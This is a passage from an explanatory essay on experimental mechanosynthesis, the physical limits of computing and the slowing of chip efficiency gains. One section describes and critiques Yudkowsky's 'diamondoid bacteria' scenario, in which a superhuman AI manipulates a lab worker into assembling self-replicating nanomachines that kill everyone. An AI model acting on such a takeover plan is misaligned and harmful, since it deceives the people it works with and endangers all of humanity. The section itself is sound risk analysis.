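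Pressing a second molecule against the bridge could add two more carbons and make a four-carbon chain. The researchers repeated each step of a sequence that ends with two such chains side by side.

| Step | Intended result | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place the first two-carbon unit | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second unit beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
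| Extend one unit to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other unit | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Multiplying the four rates gives about a 70 percent chance of completing the eight-carbon structure without a mistake, once the reactive sites are ready. The last step seems to be the hardest, perhaps because the molecule can attach to the neighboring finished chain, though with only 32 trials the lower success rate could be due to chance. In the largest demonstration, the researchers arranged nine two-carbon units in an X. Such units lasted for days to weeks at 4 K.

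The researchers have to infer what they made from images. They compare the image of each product with a simulated one, and they check how images of the used molecule have changed, which shows what it has lost or gained. *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene* (2026), by CBN researchers, describes another way to make the two-carbon bridge, which uses electrons to strip the hydrogen from acetylene that has landed on silicon. This method supports the identification of the bridge, but it cannot put the bridge in a chosen place because the acetylene lands at random. No one had reported the four-carbon structure before, so its identification depends more on simulation.

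Results were much worse on bare silicon. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same molecule on a surface without hydrogen, and it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 trials. In many of the others, it pulled out a silicon atom instead. At that success rate, the researchers could aim for a particular structure only if it took about five steps or fewer.

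They then redesigned the molecule to make the unwanted reaction the only one. They shortened its legs and replaced the germanium with carbon, which strengthened the bond that had been breaking. The new molecule removed silicon in all 63 trials at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and never left carbon behind. They used it to cut an L-shaped pattern about ten atoms in size.

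This is the most impressive result in the series because the researchers predicted the effect of the change and then observed it. But the perfect score refers only to the type of reaction. In some cases, pulling out one silicon atom also knocked loose a second, which the researchers had to remove in another operation.

### What this settles

Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection was that a tool would often be unable to release the atom it carried. Cowie and colleagues got a tool to release its carbon in the right place more than nine times in ten, using a straight pull without the twist in Drexler's drawing. The objection has failed as a general argument against mechanosynthesis, but Smalley had noticed a real difficulty. On bare silicon, the same molecule released its carbon only about half the time. Preparing the surface differently solved the problem. Biostasis concludes that in these limited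 systems both of Smalley's finger problems are "design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions", which seems right.

His objection about the "very, very short list" of workable reactions has held up better. CBN has published four reactions, which remove hydrogen from silicon, remove silicon from silicon, attach a pair of carbon atoms to silicon, and attach another pair to the first. According to Biostasis, conference abstracts indicate that there is also work on two-carbon groups that carry hydrogen. The four published reactions come from one research program in its first year of publication, so they are weak evidence of how long the list could become.

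Moriarty's remark about hydrogen is now out of date, at least for silicon. The experimental program he wanted now exists, funded by the Canadian government and CBN's parent company. However, the reaction in *Nanosystems* takes place on diamond. It should release energy there as well, because the tool's carbon binds hydrogen with about 5.8 electronvolts and a diamond-like cage binds it with a little over 4. Making a clean, flat diamond probe and imaging its atoms may be much harder than the reaction.

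The experiments also bear on Drexler's method of working from calculations. When the researchers pull the molecule back, either the germanium–carbon bond (calculated strength 5.20 electronvolts) or the silicon–carbon bond (5.14 electronvolts) can break. By these figures the silicon bond should break first, leaving the carbon on the tool, but the germanium bond nearly always does. The difference is too small for such calculations to settle, so the researchers had to find out by experiment. Calculation was a good guide where the gap was larger, as with the redesigned molecule.

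All these results come from one company, CBN, which has filed patents on the methods and hopes to sell the technology. Blue and colleagues state that their data are not public because they are part of CBN's intellectual property, although academics can request them. The papers are detailed enough for another well-equipped laboratory to attempt the same reactions, and success there would be stronger evidence than further trials in Ottawa.

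### How errors compound

A 93 percent success rate is excellent for a new reaction but far too low for manufacturing without error correction. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 48% | 0.07% | practically zero |
| 97% | 74% | 5% | practically zero |
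| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

At a success rate of 93 percent per step, it would take about 1,400 attempts on average to build one perfect structure of 100 steps. For an even chance of completing n steps without an error, the error rate per step must be no more than about 0.69/n. Drexler's target for his smallest assembler was one error in 100 million operations. CBN's error rate for placing carbon is nearly seven million times higher.

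Even for silicon, which had no failures in 163 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.8 percent. At that rate, a sequence of 100 steps would finish without a failure only about one time in six.

These figures all assume that nobody inspects the work until the end, but CBN's researchers inspect it after every step. If they could repair nine errors out of ten, the success rate per step would rise from 93 percent to 99.3 percent, and the chance of finishing 100 steps without an error would rise from 0.07 percent to about 50 percent. They could also build in sections. A ten-step section comes out perfect about half the time, so they could discard the defective ones and finish ten good sections in roughly 200 steps. They would then need a reliable way to join the sections, which nobody has demonstrated.

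Whether an error can be repaired depends on its type. The researchers can already pick up a stray silicon atom, and the 2017 experiments suggest a way to replace a missing hydrogen, an error that occurred in nine of Cowie and colleagues' 351 operations. Another 11 operations produced features that the researchers could not identify. Removing an unknown carbon structure without damaging its surroundings would be much harder, and they have not reported doing it.

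A group in Delft showed in 2016 that long sequences of atomic manipulations are possible. It built a one-kilobyte memory by moving gaps in a layer of chlorine atoms, using many thousands of automatic steps. A misplaced gap did little harm because the machine could move it again. Covalent bonds are harder to undo, which makes errors harder to correct but the finished products more useful.

### What is still missing

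No one has yet built diamond this way. Each carbon atom in CBN's chains is bonded to two neighbors, compared with four in diamond, and the longest chain has four carbons. The patterns also lie in a single layer on the surface. Building upward would mean attaching new material to carbon that is only a few bonds from the silicon, while keeping half-finished structures stable.

The work is also slow, because each operation requires several images and an STM image usually takes a minute or more. If one operation took ten minutes, the process would run 600 million times slower than the arm Drexler designed. Making objects large enough to see would require vast numbers of tools working at once, but CBN uses one at a time.

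Each tool also works only once. After it delivers its two carbon atoms, the researchers leave it in place and move to another. This works in a laboratory, but the tool molecule weighs about twenty times as much as the carbon it delivers, and chemists have to make it by ordinary chemical synthesis. A factory would need to reload its tools, as Drexler's arm was supposed to do.

CBN carried out all its reactions in an ultra-high vacuum at 77 K or below. Room temperature is probably not an absolute barrier, because in 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues in Osaka wrote patterns at that temperature by swapping silicon and tin atoms between a tip and a surface. But Alonso Perez and colleagues regard that combination of materials as lucky and think the method does not carry over easily to others. At higher temperatures, the loose silicon atoms and wandering reactive sites that CBN already sees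 at 4 K and 77 K would probably move more often.

Mechanosynthesis experiments have not yet shown machines making machines. The microscope, the probe and the molecules all come from conventional engineering and chemistry, and mechanosynthesis has not produced a working part for any of them. Jones's challenges about friction, motors and seals concern moving parts, so these experiments have little bearing on them. The experiments do provide a small part of the last thing he asked for, a practical route from existing laboratories.

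Moriarty has not given up on the larger goal. Alonso Perez and colleagues, with Moriarty as corresponding author, ask whether AI that prepares tips and corrects errors could bring something like Drexler's nanofactory closer. They answer that atomically precise manufacturing would demand "much more than manipulation protocols alone", including software that recognizes what is in the microscope's images and chooses the next step. Parts of this exist, as other groups have used reinforcement learning to train software to pull molecules out of a layer one at a time and to place silver atoms precisely. The Nottingham group is now training its own system with measurements of force as well as current.

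### Diamondoid bacteria

Advanced nanotechnology also appears in arguments about whether AI could kill everyone. The best-known example is the "diamondoid bacteria" scenario that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, described in a 2022 essay. In it, a superhuman AI sends DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes proteins to order, then persuades somebody to mix the proteins. They form a primitive nanofactory, which builds a better one, which builds bacteria-sized machines out of diamond-like material. These machines copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the world in the wind, and kill everybody at the same moment. Yudkowsky presented this as a lower bound on what such an AI could do and expected a real one to find something better.

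In 2023 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a rebuttal, *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*. It connects the scenario to diamond mechanosynthesis, particularly the Nanofactory Collaboration of Freitas and Merkle, and argues that this research had nearly stalled. Titotal asked Moriarty about it and reported that the obstacle was diamond itself, not the quality of the microscopes.

The rebuttal's claim about diamond is still correct, but later events have undercut its description of the field as stalled. Merkle, Freitas and their colleagues received a patent on mechanosynthesis in the same year, and the first experimental results appeared a little over two years later. A lack of published experiments does not reliably show that a technology has stalled, especially when a private company is doing the work.

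Still, the new results bring diamondoid bacteria only slightly closer. Like a nanofactory, a machine operating in the open air would need a sealed chamber to use CBN's uncapped carbon atoms. It would also have to find energy, make its own tools and copy all its parts. CBN has spent years, with a large team and custom microscopes, placing a few carbon atoms in a vacuum.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, one commenter argues that the rebuttal's target is too narrow because the term should cover more than diamond mechanosynthesis. It could include, for example, living cells that use materials only factories can make in quantity today, such as diamond or carbon nanotubes. If humans could eventually develop such things, he says, then AI of human ability could too, perhaps much faster. This version does not depend on a mechanical arm that places carbon atoms, so the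 difficulties of diamond mechanosynthesis do not refute it. CBN's success does not support it either, because results from a vacuum chamber at 77 K do not show what a modified cell could do.

The remaining disagreement is about how much laboratory work a very capable AI could skip. CBN's experience suggests it could skip some, since calculations pointed to a better tool for removing silicon, and an AI could screen far more designs than a team of chemists. But the researchers could not calculate which of two nearly equal bonds would break, and only by running the experiments did they discover that some molecules snapped and some atoms came loose. To build diamond this way, an AI would have to run a great many more experiments, on a surface where nobody has yet reported the first step.

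## What the laws of physics allow a computer to do

The classic singularity forecast also depends on computers continuing to improve. Physics sets numerical limits on how little heat erasing information can release, how many operations a given amount of energy can drive, how much information fits into a given space, and how fast signals can travel. These limits apply to any machine, including whatever replaces silicon.

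### Erasing a bit

In the 1950s von Neumann guessed that every logical operation must give off at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), by the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, showed that this was too pessimistic and tied the heat to operations whose input can't be worked out from their output. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so it can run backward and in principle need not give off any heat. Erasure sets a bit to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states of the memory become one and the earlier value can't be recovered.

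The laws of motion never merge two states of an isolated system, so the difference between them has to go somewhere. It usually ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat:

E ≥ kT ln 2

At room temperature (300 K), the Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit erased. At that limit, one watt could power about 3.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> erasures a second.

Several groups have since measured the heat. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles*, a 2024 review, describes experiments in which a tiny bead moved between two traps. The heat from erasing the bead's position fell to the limit but not below it. In another experiment, a logically reversible operation gave off only 0.01 kT, about a seventieth of the limit. The limit therefore applies to erasing information, not to all computing. In 1973 Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett showed that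 any computation can run entirely in reversible steps, though nobody has built a practical computer that works this way.

Landauer (1994) wrote in *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding* that most of the plausible early conjectures about the physical limits of computing, including some of his own, had turned out to be wrong. The limits that have survived often hold only under conditions that are easy to overlook.

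### Energy and speed

Each step of an ordinary computation has to leave the machine in a state that differs from the last one. In quantum mechanics, an observer can tell two states apart with certainty only if they are orthogonal, which means that their overlap is zero. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy needs a time of at least

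t ≥ h/4E

to reach an orthogonal state, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10<sup>−34</sup> joule-seconds. It can therefore make at most 4E/h such changes a second.

The proof is short. A quantum state is a mixture of components with definite energies E<sub>n</sub> and probabilities p<sub>n</sub>, and each component turns like a clock hand at a rate proportional to its energy. With ħ = h/2π, the overlap between the state now and the state at time t is

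S = Σ p<sub>n</sub>e<sup>−iE<sub>n</sub>t/ħ</sup>

For every x ≥ 0, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to each component and adding up gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S

When the states are orthogonal, S is zero, so its real and imaginary parts both vanish. That leaves 4Et/h ≥ 1, which is the theorem.

The rate of 4E/h applies to a system that flips back and forth between two states. A system that runs through a long sequence of different states can reach only half that rate, about 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> operations a second for each joule. According to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025), real quantum computers can reach the bound if one counts only the energy of the interactions that drive their logic gates, while most information processing in living things is far slower.

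The theorem does not by itself cap computing speed, though many physicists have read it that way. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a theoretical quantum computer whose clock is spread over many steps at once. The timing of each operation is very uncertain, but the uncertainties are linked, so the operations still happen in the right order. However long the computation, the machine passes through only about three orthogonal states, and the ratio of its speed to its energy grows with the number of steps. But it needs an extra quantum bit for every step. Jordan concludes that a cap on speed also requires limits on how densely a machine can store information and how fast signals can cross it.

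### Size and distance

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on density in 1981. If a box could hold unlimited entropy, somebody could lower it into a black hole and reduce the total entropy of the universe, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. To prevent this, a system of energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most

I ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

bits, where c is the speed of light. For one kilogram in a one-liter sphere, this comes to 1.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits. As Bekenstein and Schiffer (1990), in *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information*, put it, information "must take up space, must weigh".

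The Bekenstein bound also has conditions. *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (Hayden and Wang, 2023) tested it on a model communication channel. The bound limited how many ordinary bits and quantum bits the receiver could get, but it did not generally limit zero-bits, a weaker kind of quantum information, unless the sender was also restricted. This exception does not provide a way to store more ordinary data.

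The speed of light already affects existing computers. Light travels six centimeters during one cycle of a 5-gigahertz processor, which is not much more than the width of a large chip, and signals in wires are slower. Igor Markov, a specialist in chip design, points out in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) that one clock cycle is now far too short for a signal to cross a whole chip. He also draws on a 1988 theorem by David Fisher about how much parallel computing can help.

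The theorem follows from the limited speed of signals. In t steps, a signal can reach a number of processors proportional to t<sup>3</sup> in three-dimensional space, and each can do at most t steps of work. The total work that can contribute to one answer is therefore proportional to t<sup>4</sup>. Ignoring constant factors, a job that takes one processor 10<sup>12</sup> steps would take at least 1,000 steps on an unlimited number of processors, or 10,000 if they all lie on a flat chip. Markov considers this one of the few fundamental limits that come reasonably close to practice.

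### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd of MIT calculated what these laws would allow a one-kilogram, one-liter computer to do. He assumed that the computer could use all its mass as energy for computation. By E = mc<sup>2</sup>, one kilogram is equivalent to 9.0 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules, and multiplying by 4/h gives 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second. Dividing the energy among more logic gates does not change the total, because each gate then runs more slowly.

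Lloyd calculated that the same energy, as radiation filling the liter, could store 2.1 × 10<sup>31</sup> bits, about 75 billion times fewer than Bekenstein's bound allows. Each bit could flip 2.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> times a second, or more than eight billion times in the third of a nanosecond light would take to cross the machine. The ultimate laptop would therefore have to do nearly all its work in parallel.

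The machine would also reach about 600 million kelvin, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Correcting errors means erasing information, which produces heat. Even if fewer than one operation in ten billion went wrong, the machine would have to take in and give off 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, slightly more than the Sun radiates. Lloyd concludes that any real machine would have to run much more slowly.

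Present computers fall so far short partly because nearly all their energy is in the mass of their atoms, where they can't use it to compute, and partly because they use billions of electrons to store one bit. Lloyd also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus and computes with the electrical forces between particles. It would do about 10<sup>40</sup> operations a second. Getting data in and out would be slow, since reading 10<sup>23</sup> bits one after another at 10<sup>12</sup> bits a second takes over 3,000 years.

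*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the speed of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, as 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The ultimate laptop is 5.5 × 10<sup>35</sup> times as fast, a gap of about 119 doublings, which would take 237 years at one doubling every two years. Matching the speed of the kilogram of ordinary matter would take 83 doublings, or 166 years at the same rate.

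The starting point has little effect on these figures. A chip ten times faster than the H100 would shorten either wait by less than seven years. The comparison also treats a 16-bit arithmetic operation as a single logical operation, although it takes thousands. Counting each as 10,000 would shorten either wait by another 27 years. Lloyd himself estimated 250 years, starting from the computers of 2000.

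### A limit for the whole universe

Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), asked how much computing any civilization could ever do. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so distant galaxies will eventually recede too fast for anything sent from here to reach them. They imagined self-copying machines that spread out at nearly the speed of light, turn the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. Only an eighth of the volume inside the present horizon is close enough for the radiation to get back, and the expansion stretches that radiation until, on average, an eighth of its energy is left. The civilization could collect about 3.5 × 10<sup>67</sup> joules in total.

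An accelerating universe also has a lowest natural temperature, about 3 × 10<sup>−30</sup> K, and cooling a computer below it takes a constant supply of energy. At that temperature, kT ln 2 is about 2.6 × 10<sup>−53</sup> joules. Dividing the total energy by this amount gives 1.35 × 10<sup>120</sup> bits. A perfectly reversible computer would not have to use up energy for every step, but Krauss and Starkman get the same number when they calculate how much information the collected energy could hold.

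Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years. They do not show how they get this figure from their limit of 1.35 × 10<sup>120</sup> bits processed, but reaching that limit from a single bit takes 399 doublings, or 599 years at eighteen months each. Starting from the roughly 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations that one H100 GPU can do in a year would leave fewer than 500 years. The result also assumes that the dark energy accelerating the universe's expansion stays constant. If it grows stronger, the limit becomes much tighter, and if it fades away, there may be no such limit.

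### Limits that engineers meet first

Markov says bounds like these are too loose to limit practical computers. He reports that Lloyd's bound would allow Moore's law to continue for 150 years. The figure in Lloyd's paper is 250, but the difference doesn't affect Markov's argument. In 2014 the chip industry's road map projected that Moore's law would last only another ten to twenty years, for technical and economic reasons.

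The chip industry's forecasters had expected processors to reach 10 gigahertz in the generation that came out around 2008, but those chips ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz. Physics allows much faster switching, but heat set a practical limit. No one could have predicted that limit from a bound based on converting a kilogram of matter into energy.

Yet Markov's best example is a limit that did not hold. Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask, and light cannot be focused to an arbitrarily small spot. For the 193-nanometer light that the industry used and the best available lenses, the standard formula gives a smallest feature of about 69 nanometers. Engineers used the same light for several further generations of chips, down to the one called 14-nanometer. (The names of chip generations are labels more than measurements, but the finest features were far smaller than 69 nanometers.)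 They lit the mask from the side and distorted its pattern so that the blurred image came out in the right shape. They also printed dense patterns in several passes. These methods obeyed the laws of optics but avoided the formula's assumption that a simple image of the mask had to appear on the chip in one exposure.

Something similar happened when the insulating layer inside transistors became only a few atoms thick and began to leak current. Engineers changed the shape of the transistor so that it could use a thicker layer. Markov advises looking for the assumptions behind a limit when progress gets close to it.

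### What physics rules out

These laws rule out a literal singularity, because a finite machine with finite energy cannot compute infinitely fast. They also rule out endless exponential growth. But this does little to weaken the forecasts. If computing speed grew hyperbolically from the H100's level, with the first doubling taking two years and each later one taking half as long as the one before, the formula would give an infinite speed after four years. It would pass Lloyd's limit only about 2 × 10<sup>−28</sup> seconds earlier.

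The speed of light would stop such growth somewhat sooner. After about 58 doublings, the computer would have to double its speed in less time than light takes to cross Lloyd's one-liter machine. By then it would be about 10<sup>17</sup> times faster than when it started. A forecaster who dropped the claim of infinite growth and predicted only the first fifty doublings would still be predicting the transformation that critics doubt.

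Kurzweil's threshold for 2045 is a billion times the capacity of all human brains, or 10<sup>35</sup> calculations a second by his figures. That is well within the physical limits on speed, since by Lloyd's calculation a kilogram of ordinary matter could do a hundred thousand times as many.

Energy is a bigger problem. If each calculation erased just one bit at room temperature, 10<sup>35</sup> calculations a second would take 290 trillion watts, about fifteen times as much power as humanity now uses. Useful calculations need more than that. Ho and colleagues estimate that even an ideal conventional processor would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation. At 3,000, with every switch at the Landauer limit, the power required would be about five times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Kurzweil's threshold therefore depends on reversible computing or something equally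 new, at least if the machines stay on this planet. This objection doesn't apply to Good's argument, which sets no such threshold, and nobody has shown that an intelligence explosion needs anything close to 10<sup>35</sup> calculations a second.

An argument from physics against a transformation in the next few decades therefore has to use limits much closer to present machines. These limits are less certain because they depend on particular materials and designs that engineers may replace. Ho and colleagues estimate that chips built with CMOS, the transistor technology in almost all present processors, could become about 200 times more energy-efficient than those of 2023. That is fewer than eight doublings, compared with 119 for the ultimate laptop, but the estimate does not apply to chips built in other ways.

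## Why chips are getting harder to improve

For about thirty years, making transistors smaller also made them faster and reduced the power they used. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the rule behind this in 1974, and chipmakers could rely on it until about 2005. They have kept packing more transistors onto each chip since then, but shrinking transistors no longer automatically brings most of the gains in speed and power use.

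### Dennard scaling and how it ended

To switch a transistor on and off, a chip charges a small capacitance C to a voltage V and then drains it. Each cycle turns CV² of energy into heat, so a transistor that switches f times a second uses CV²f of power. Dennard's rule was to reduce the voltage along with the transistor's dimensions. The table shows the effect of making transistors 30 percent smaller, with and without lowering the voltage.

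| Quantity | Voltage falls too | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | 2× | 2× |
| Capacitance | 0.7× | 0.7× |
| Voltage | 0.7× | 1× |
| Clock speed | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Power per transistor | 0.5× | 1× |
| Heat per area | 1× | 2× |

As long as the voltage kept falling, each generation of chips could hold twice as many transistors and run 40 percent faster without getting hotter.

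The voltage stopped falling because a transistor is an imperfect switch. Even when it is off, a few electrons have enough thermal energy to cross the barrier meant to block them. At room temperature, lowering that barrier by 60 millivolts lets about ten times as many through. When engineers cut the supply voltage, they also had to lower the barrier to keep the transistor switching fast enough, so leakage rose exponentially. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that leakage grew from 0.01 percent of switching power in chips with one-micrometer features to about 10 percent in chips with 0.1-micrometer features.

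Supply voltages were around 1 volt in 2005 and are about 0.7 volts today. Ten more generations of Dennard scaling after 2005 would have brought them down to 0.03 volts, which is below the theoretical minimum of 0.036 volts for the kind of switch used in chips at room temperature.

With the voltage stuck, chipmakers could no longer raise clock speeds without overheating the chip. Perkowitz's *The physics of novel computation* puts the plateau at 3 to 5 gigahertz. Designers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. For jobs that split into many similar pieces, they turned to graphics processing units (GPUs), which have hundreds or thousands of simpler cores. Later GPUs added circuits that do little except multiply the large tables of numbers that AI models use.

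These changes worked, but not as well as Dennard scaling had. In a 2023 conference talk, *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, Frank and Edwards report that the average performance of the world's top 500 supercomputers grew about 460-fold per decade until 2013 and only about 28-fold per decade afterward. They attribute the slowdown to the clock-speed plateau, whose effect took several years to appear because designers had other techniques to use first.

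The same talk compares two machines that each led the list. Frontier, in 2022, did about a million times as many calculations a second as ASCI Red had done in 1997 and used 25 times the power, so it was about 40,000 times as efficient. Better transistors contributed a factor of roughly 200, and better organization of the machine contributed another factor of about 200.

### Where the energy goes

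Arithmetic now takes less energy than many of a chip's other operations. The table gives rough figures that Ho and colleagues collected for 2023, in femtojoules (10<sup>−15</sup> joules).

| Action | Energy (fJ) |
|---|---|
| Switch one logic gate | 0.1–100 |
| Do one 16-bit arithmetic operation | about 150 |
| Send one bit across the chip | 600 |
| Read one bit from main memory | about 5,000 |
| Send one bit to another chip | 1,000–10,000 |

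By these figures, reading a 16-bit number from main memory takes about 500 times as much energy as doing arithmetic with it. Wires use a lot of energy because they have to be charged and drained, as transistors do, and shrinking them does not help much. A centimeter of wire on a chip has had a capacitance of about 2 picofarads for at least fifteen years. Thinner wires have slightly lower capacitance but much higher resistance, so signals travel through them more slowly.

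Memory is also too slow. According to NVIDIA, its 2026 AI chip, Rubin, can do 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second but can read only 19.2 trillion bytes a second from memory. To run at full speed, it must use each 4-bit number it reads in about 900 operations. The H100, from 2022, had to use each 8-bit number, the narrowest format it was built for, in about 590. Designers would like to keep more data on the processor itself, but the memory cells there have almost stopped shrinking. The cells in one version of TSMC's 3-nanometer process were no smaller than those in its 5-nanometer process.

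Leakage has been a smaller problem than engineers feared. If every transistor leaked 10 nanoamperes, as some older designs did, the H100's 80 billion transistors would waste 520 watts while idle. In the 2010s, chipmakers adopted transistors shaped like upright fins, with the controlling electrode on three sides. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion of these could waste as little as a hundredth of a watt in total.

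Heat removal is a tighter constraint. Frank and Edwards calculate that if chipmakers pack in transistors as densely as their roadmap plans and run them at full speed, a chip in 2037 will do almost 15 times as much work per area as in 2022 but give off about eight times as much heat. A 700-watt GPU would become a 5,600-watt one. Keeping the heat constant would mean slowing the clock from 3.18 gigahertz to 0.44 gigahertz.

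GPUs are getting hotter. The H100 has one die (a piece of silicon) and uses up to 700 watts. Rubin has two large dies and uses 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, according to AgentWiki's *Nvidia Vera Rubin*. The higher figure comes from unofficial reports but is plausible, because NVIDIA's plan for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of these chips allows 2.5 kilowatts per chip, including networking and all other equipment. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that NVIDIA cools the chips with liquid at 45 °C, which is warm enough to release its heat outdoors, often without refrigeration. NVIDIA also smooths out peaks in power use, and expects this and related measures to let a site run up to 40 percent more chips on the same power supply.

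Printing finer circuits is becoming more expensive as well as technically harder. Leading chipmakers now use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, which can print lines about 13 nanometers wide in one exposure. A newer machine from the Dutch company ASML, the only commercial supplier of this equipment, can print lines about 8 nanometers wide and costs roughly $380 million. It can expose only half as large an area at once as earlier machines, about half the size of an Nvidia H100, so makers of big AI chips would have to stitch two exposures together or use smaller dies. In 2023, the consultancy International Business Strategies estimated that a factory for 2-nanometer chips would cost about $28 billion, compared with $20 billion for the previous generation.

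### How efficient an ordinary chip could become

Ho and colleagues arrived at their 200-fold estimate for CMOS chips by considering three costs for each 4-bit operation, which are switching transistors, charging wires and leakage. They found that leakage would be at least ten times smaller than the other two in almost every case and left it out. The remaining energy is

E = Q<sub>S</sub>N + C<sub>L</sub>LNV²

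where Q<sub>S</sub> is the energy to switch one transistor, N the number of transistors that switch, C<sub>L</sub> the capacitance of a meter of wire, and L the length of wire charged for each transistor.

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (Q<sub>S</sub>) | 3 × 10<sup>−20</sup> J | 10<sup>−18</sup> J |
| Switches per operation (N) | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance (C<sub>L</sub>) | 0.2 pF/cm | 2 pF/cm |
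| Wire length per switch (L) | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Voltage (V) | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The estimate of energy per switch is the Landauer limit multiplied by ten to a hundred, so that random thermal motion does not flip the bit. The low estimate for the number of switches, 30, is based on a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. This circuit needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at any one time. The high estimate allows for control circuits and other overhead.

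At the logarithmic midpoints of these ranges, the switches and the wires each use about 5 × 10<sup>−17</sup> joules per operation, which would allow about 9 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from across the ranges many times and got a typical result of 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup>. This is lower mainly because the larger of the two energies makes up most of the total in any one draw.

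To compare this with the H100, whose narrowest format is 8 bits, they assumed that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, as it does in a simple multiplier. The limit for 16-bit operations is then 2.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> per joule, about 207 times what the H100 achieves. This estimate has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way, so efficiency in 2023 was probably between about 40 and 1,000 times below the limit.

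The next table repeats the calculation for Rubin, using NVIDIA's speeds and a power of 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts.

| Format | H100, operations per joule | Room left | Rubin, operations per joule | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 210× | 1.7–2.2 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 130–170× |
| 8-bit | 2.8 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 420× | 7.6–9.7 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 120–150× |
| 4-bit | not available | – | 15–19 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 240–310× |

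These figures leave out a faster mode that skips some of the numbers. NVIDIA includes it in its headline speed of 50 million billion operations a second.

Rubin is about three times as efficient as the H100 at 8 bits but at most 60 percent more efficient at 16 bits, partly because NVIDIA devoted more of the chip to narrow number formats. By Ho and colleagues' estimate, ordinary chips could still improve a hundredfold or more. The estimate is optimistic in one respect, because it counts only the short wires near the arithmetic circuits and omits moving data to and from memory, which uses a great deal of energy in present chips.

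Industry planners expect much less. Frank and Edwards (2025), in *Industry perspective*, read the public roadmaps as showing only about a twofold improvement in the efficiency of logic gates over the next dozen years. In their 2023 talk, they thought a further fourfold improvement might be possible before thermal noise made the gates unreliable, for a total of eightfold. Frank has a commercial reason to stress the limits of conventional chips, because he works for Vaire Computing, which is developing an alternative, but the twofold figure comes from the industry's own plans.

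The two estimates disagree largely because they measure different things. Frank and Edwards discuss single gates, while Ho and colleagues also assume that designers will waste fewer gates. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle, though a simple multiplier needs about 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip works on that format, it uses about ten times as many transistors as the multiplier needs. Removing all this overhead and improving the gates by a factor of two to eight would make the chip 20 to 80 times as efficient, which overlaps the low end of Ho and colleagues' range.

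The other big difference is voltage. Ho and colleagues allow it to fall as low as 0.1 volts, while the roadmap keeps it near 0.6. Because energy scales with the square of the voltage, going from 0.6 to 0.25 volts would cut it by a factor of nearly six, but the transistors would switch much more slowly.

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports the recent rate of improvement. At that rate, chips would use up the room for an eightfold improvement in about six years and for a 207-fold improvement in about sixteen.

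### Reusing the energy

All these estimates assume that a chip throws away the energy it puts into each transistor and wire. It doesn't have to. When a switch suddenly connects an empty capacitor to a supply at voltage V, current rushes through the resistance of the circuit and turns ½CV² into heat. Draining the capacitor to ground wastes another ½CV². If the supply voltage instead rises gradually over a time t, the current is a steady CV/t. The heat is then the square of the current times the resistance R times t, or

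E = (RC/t) × CV²

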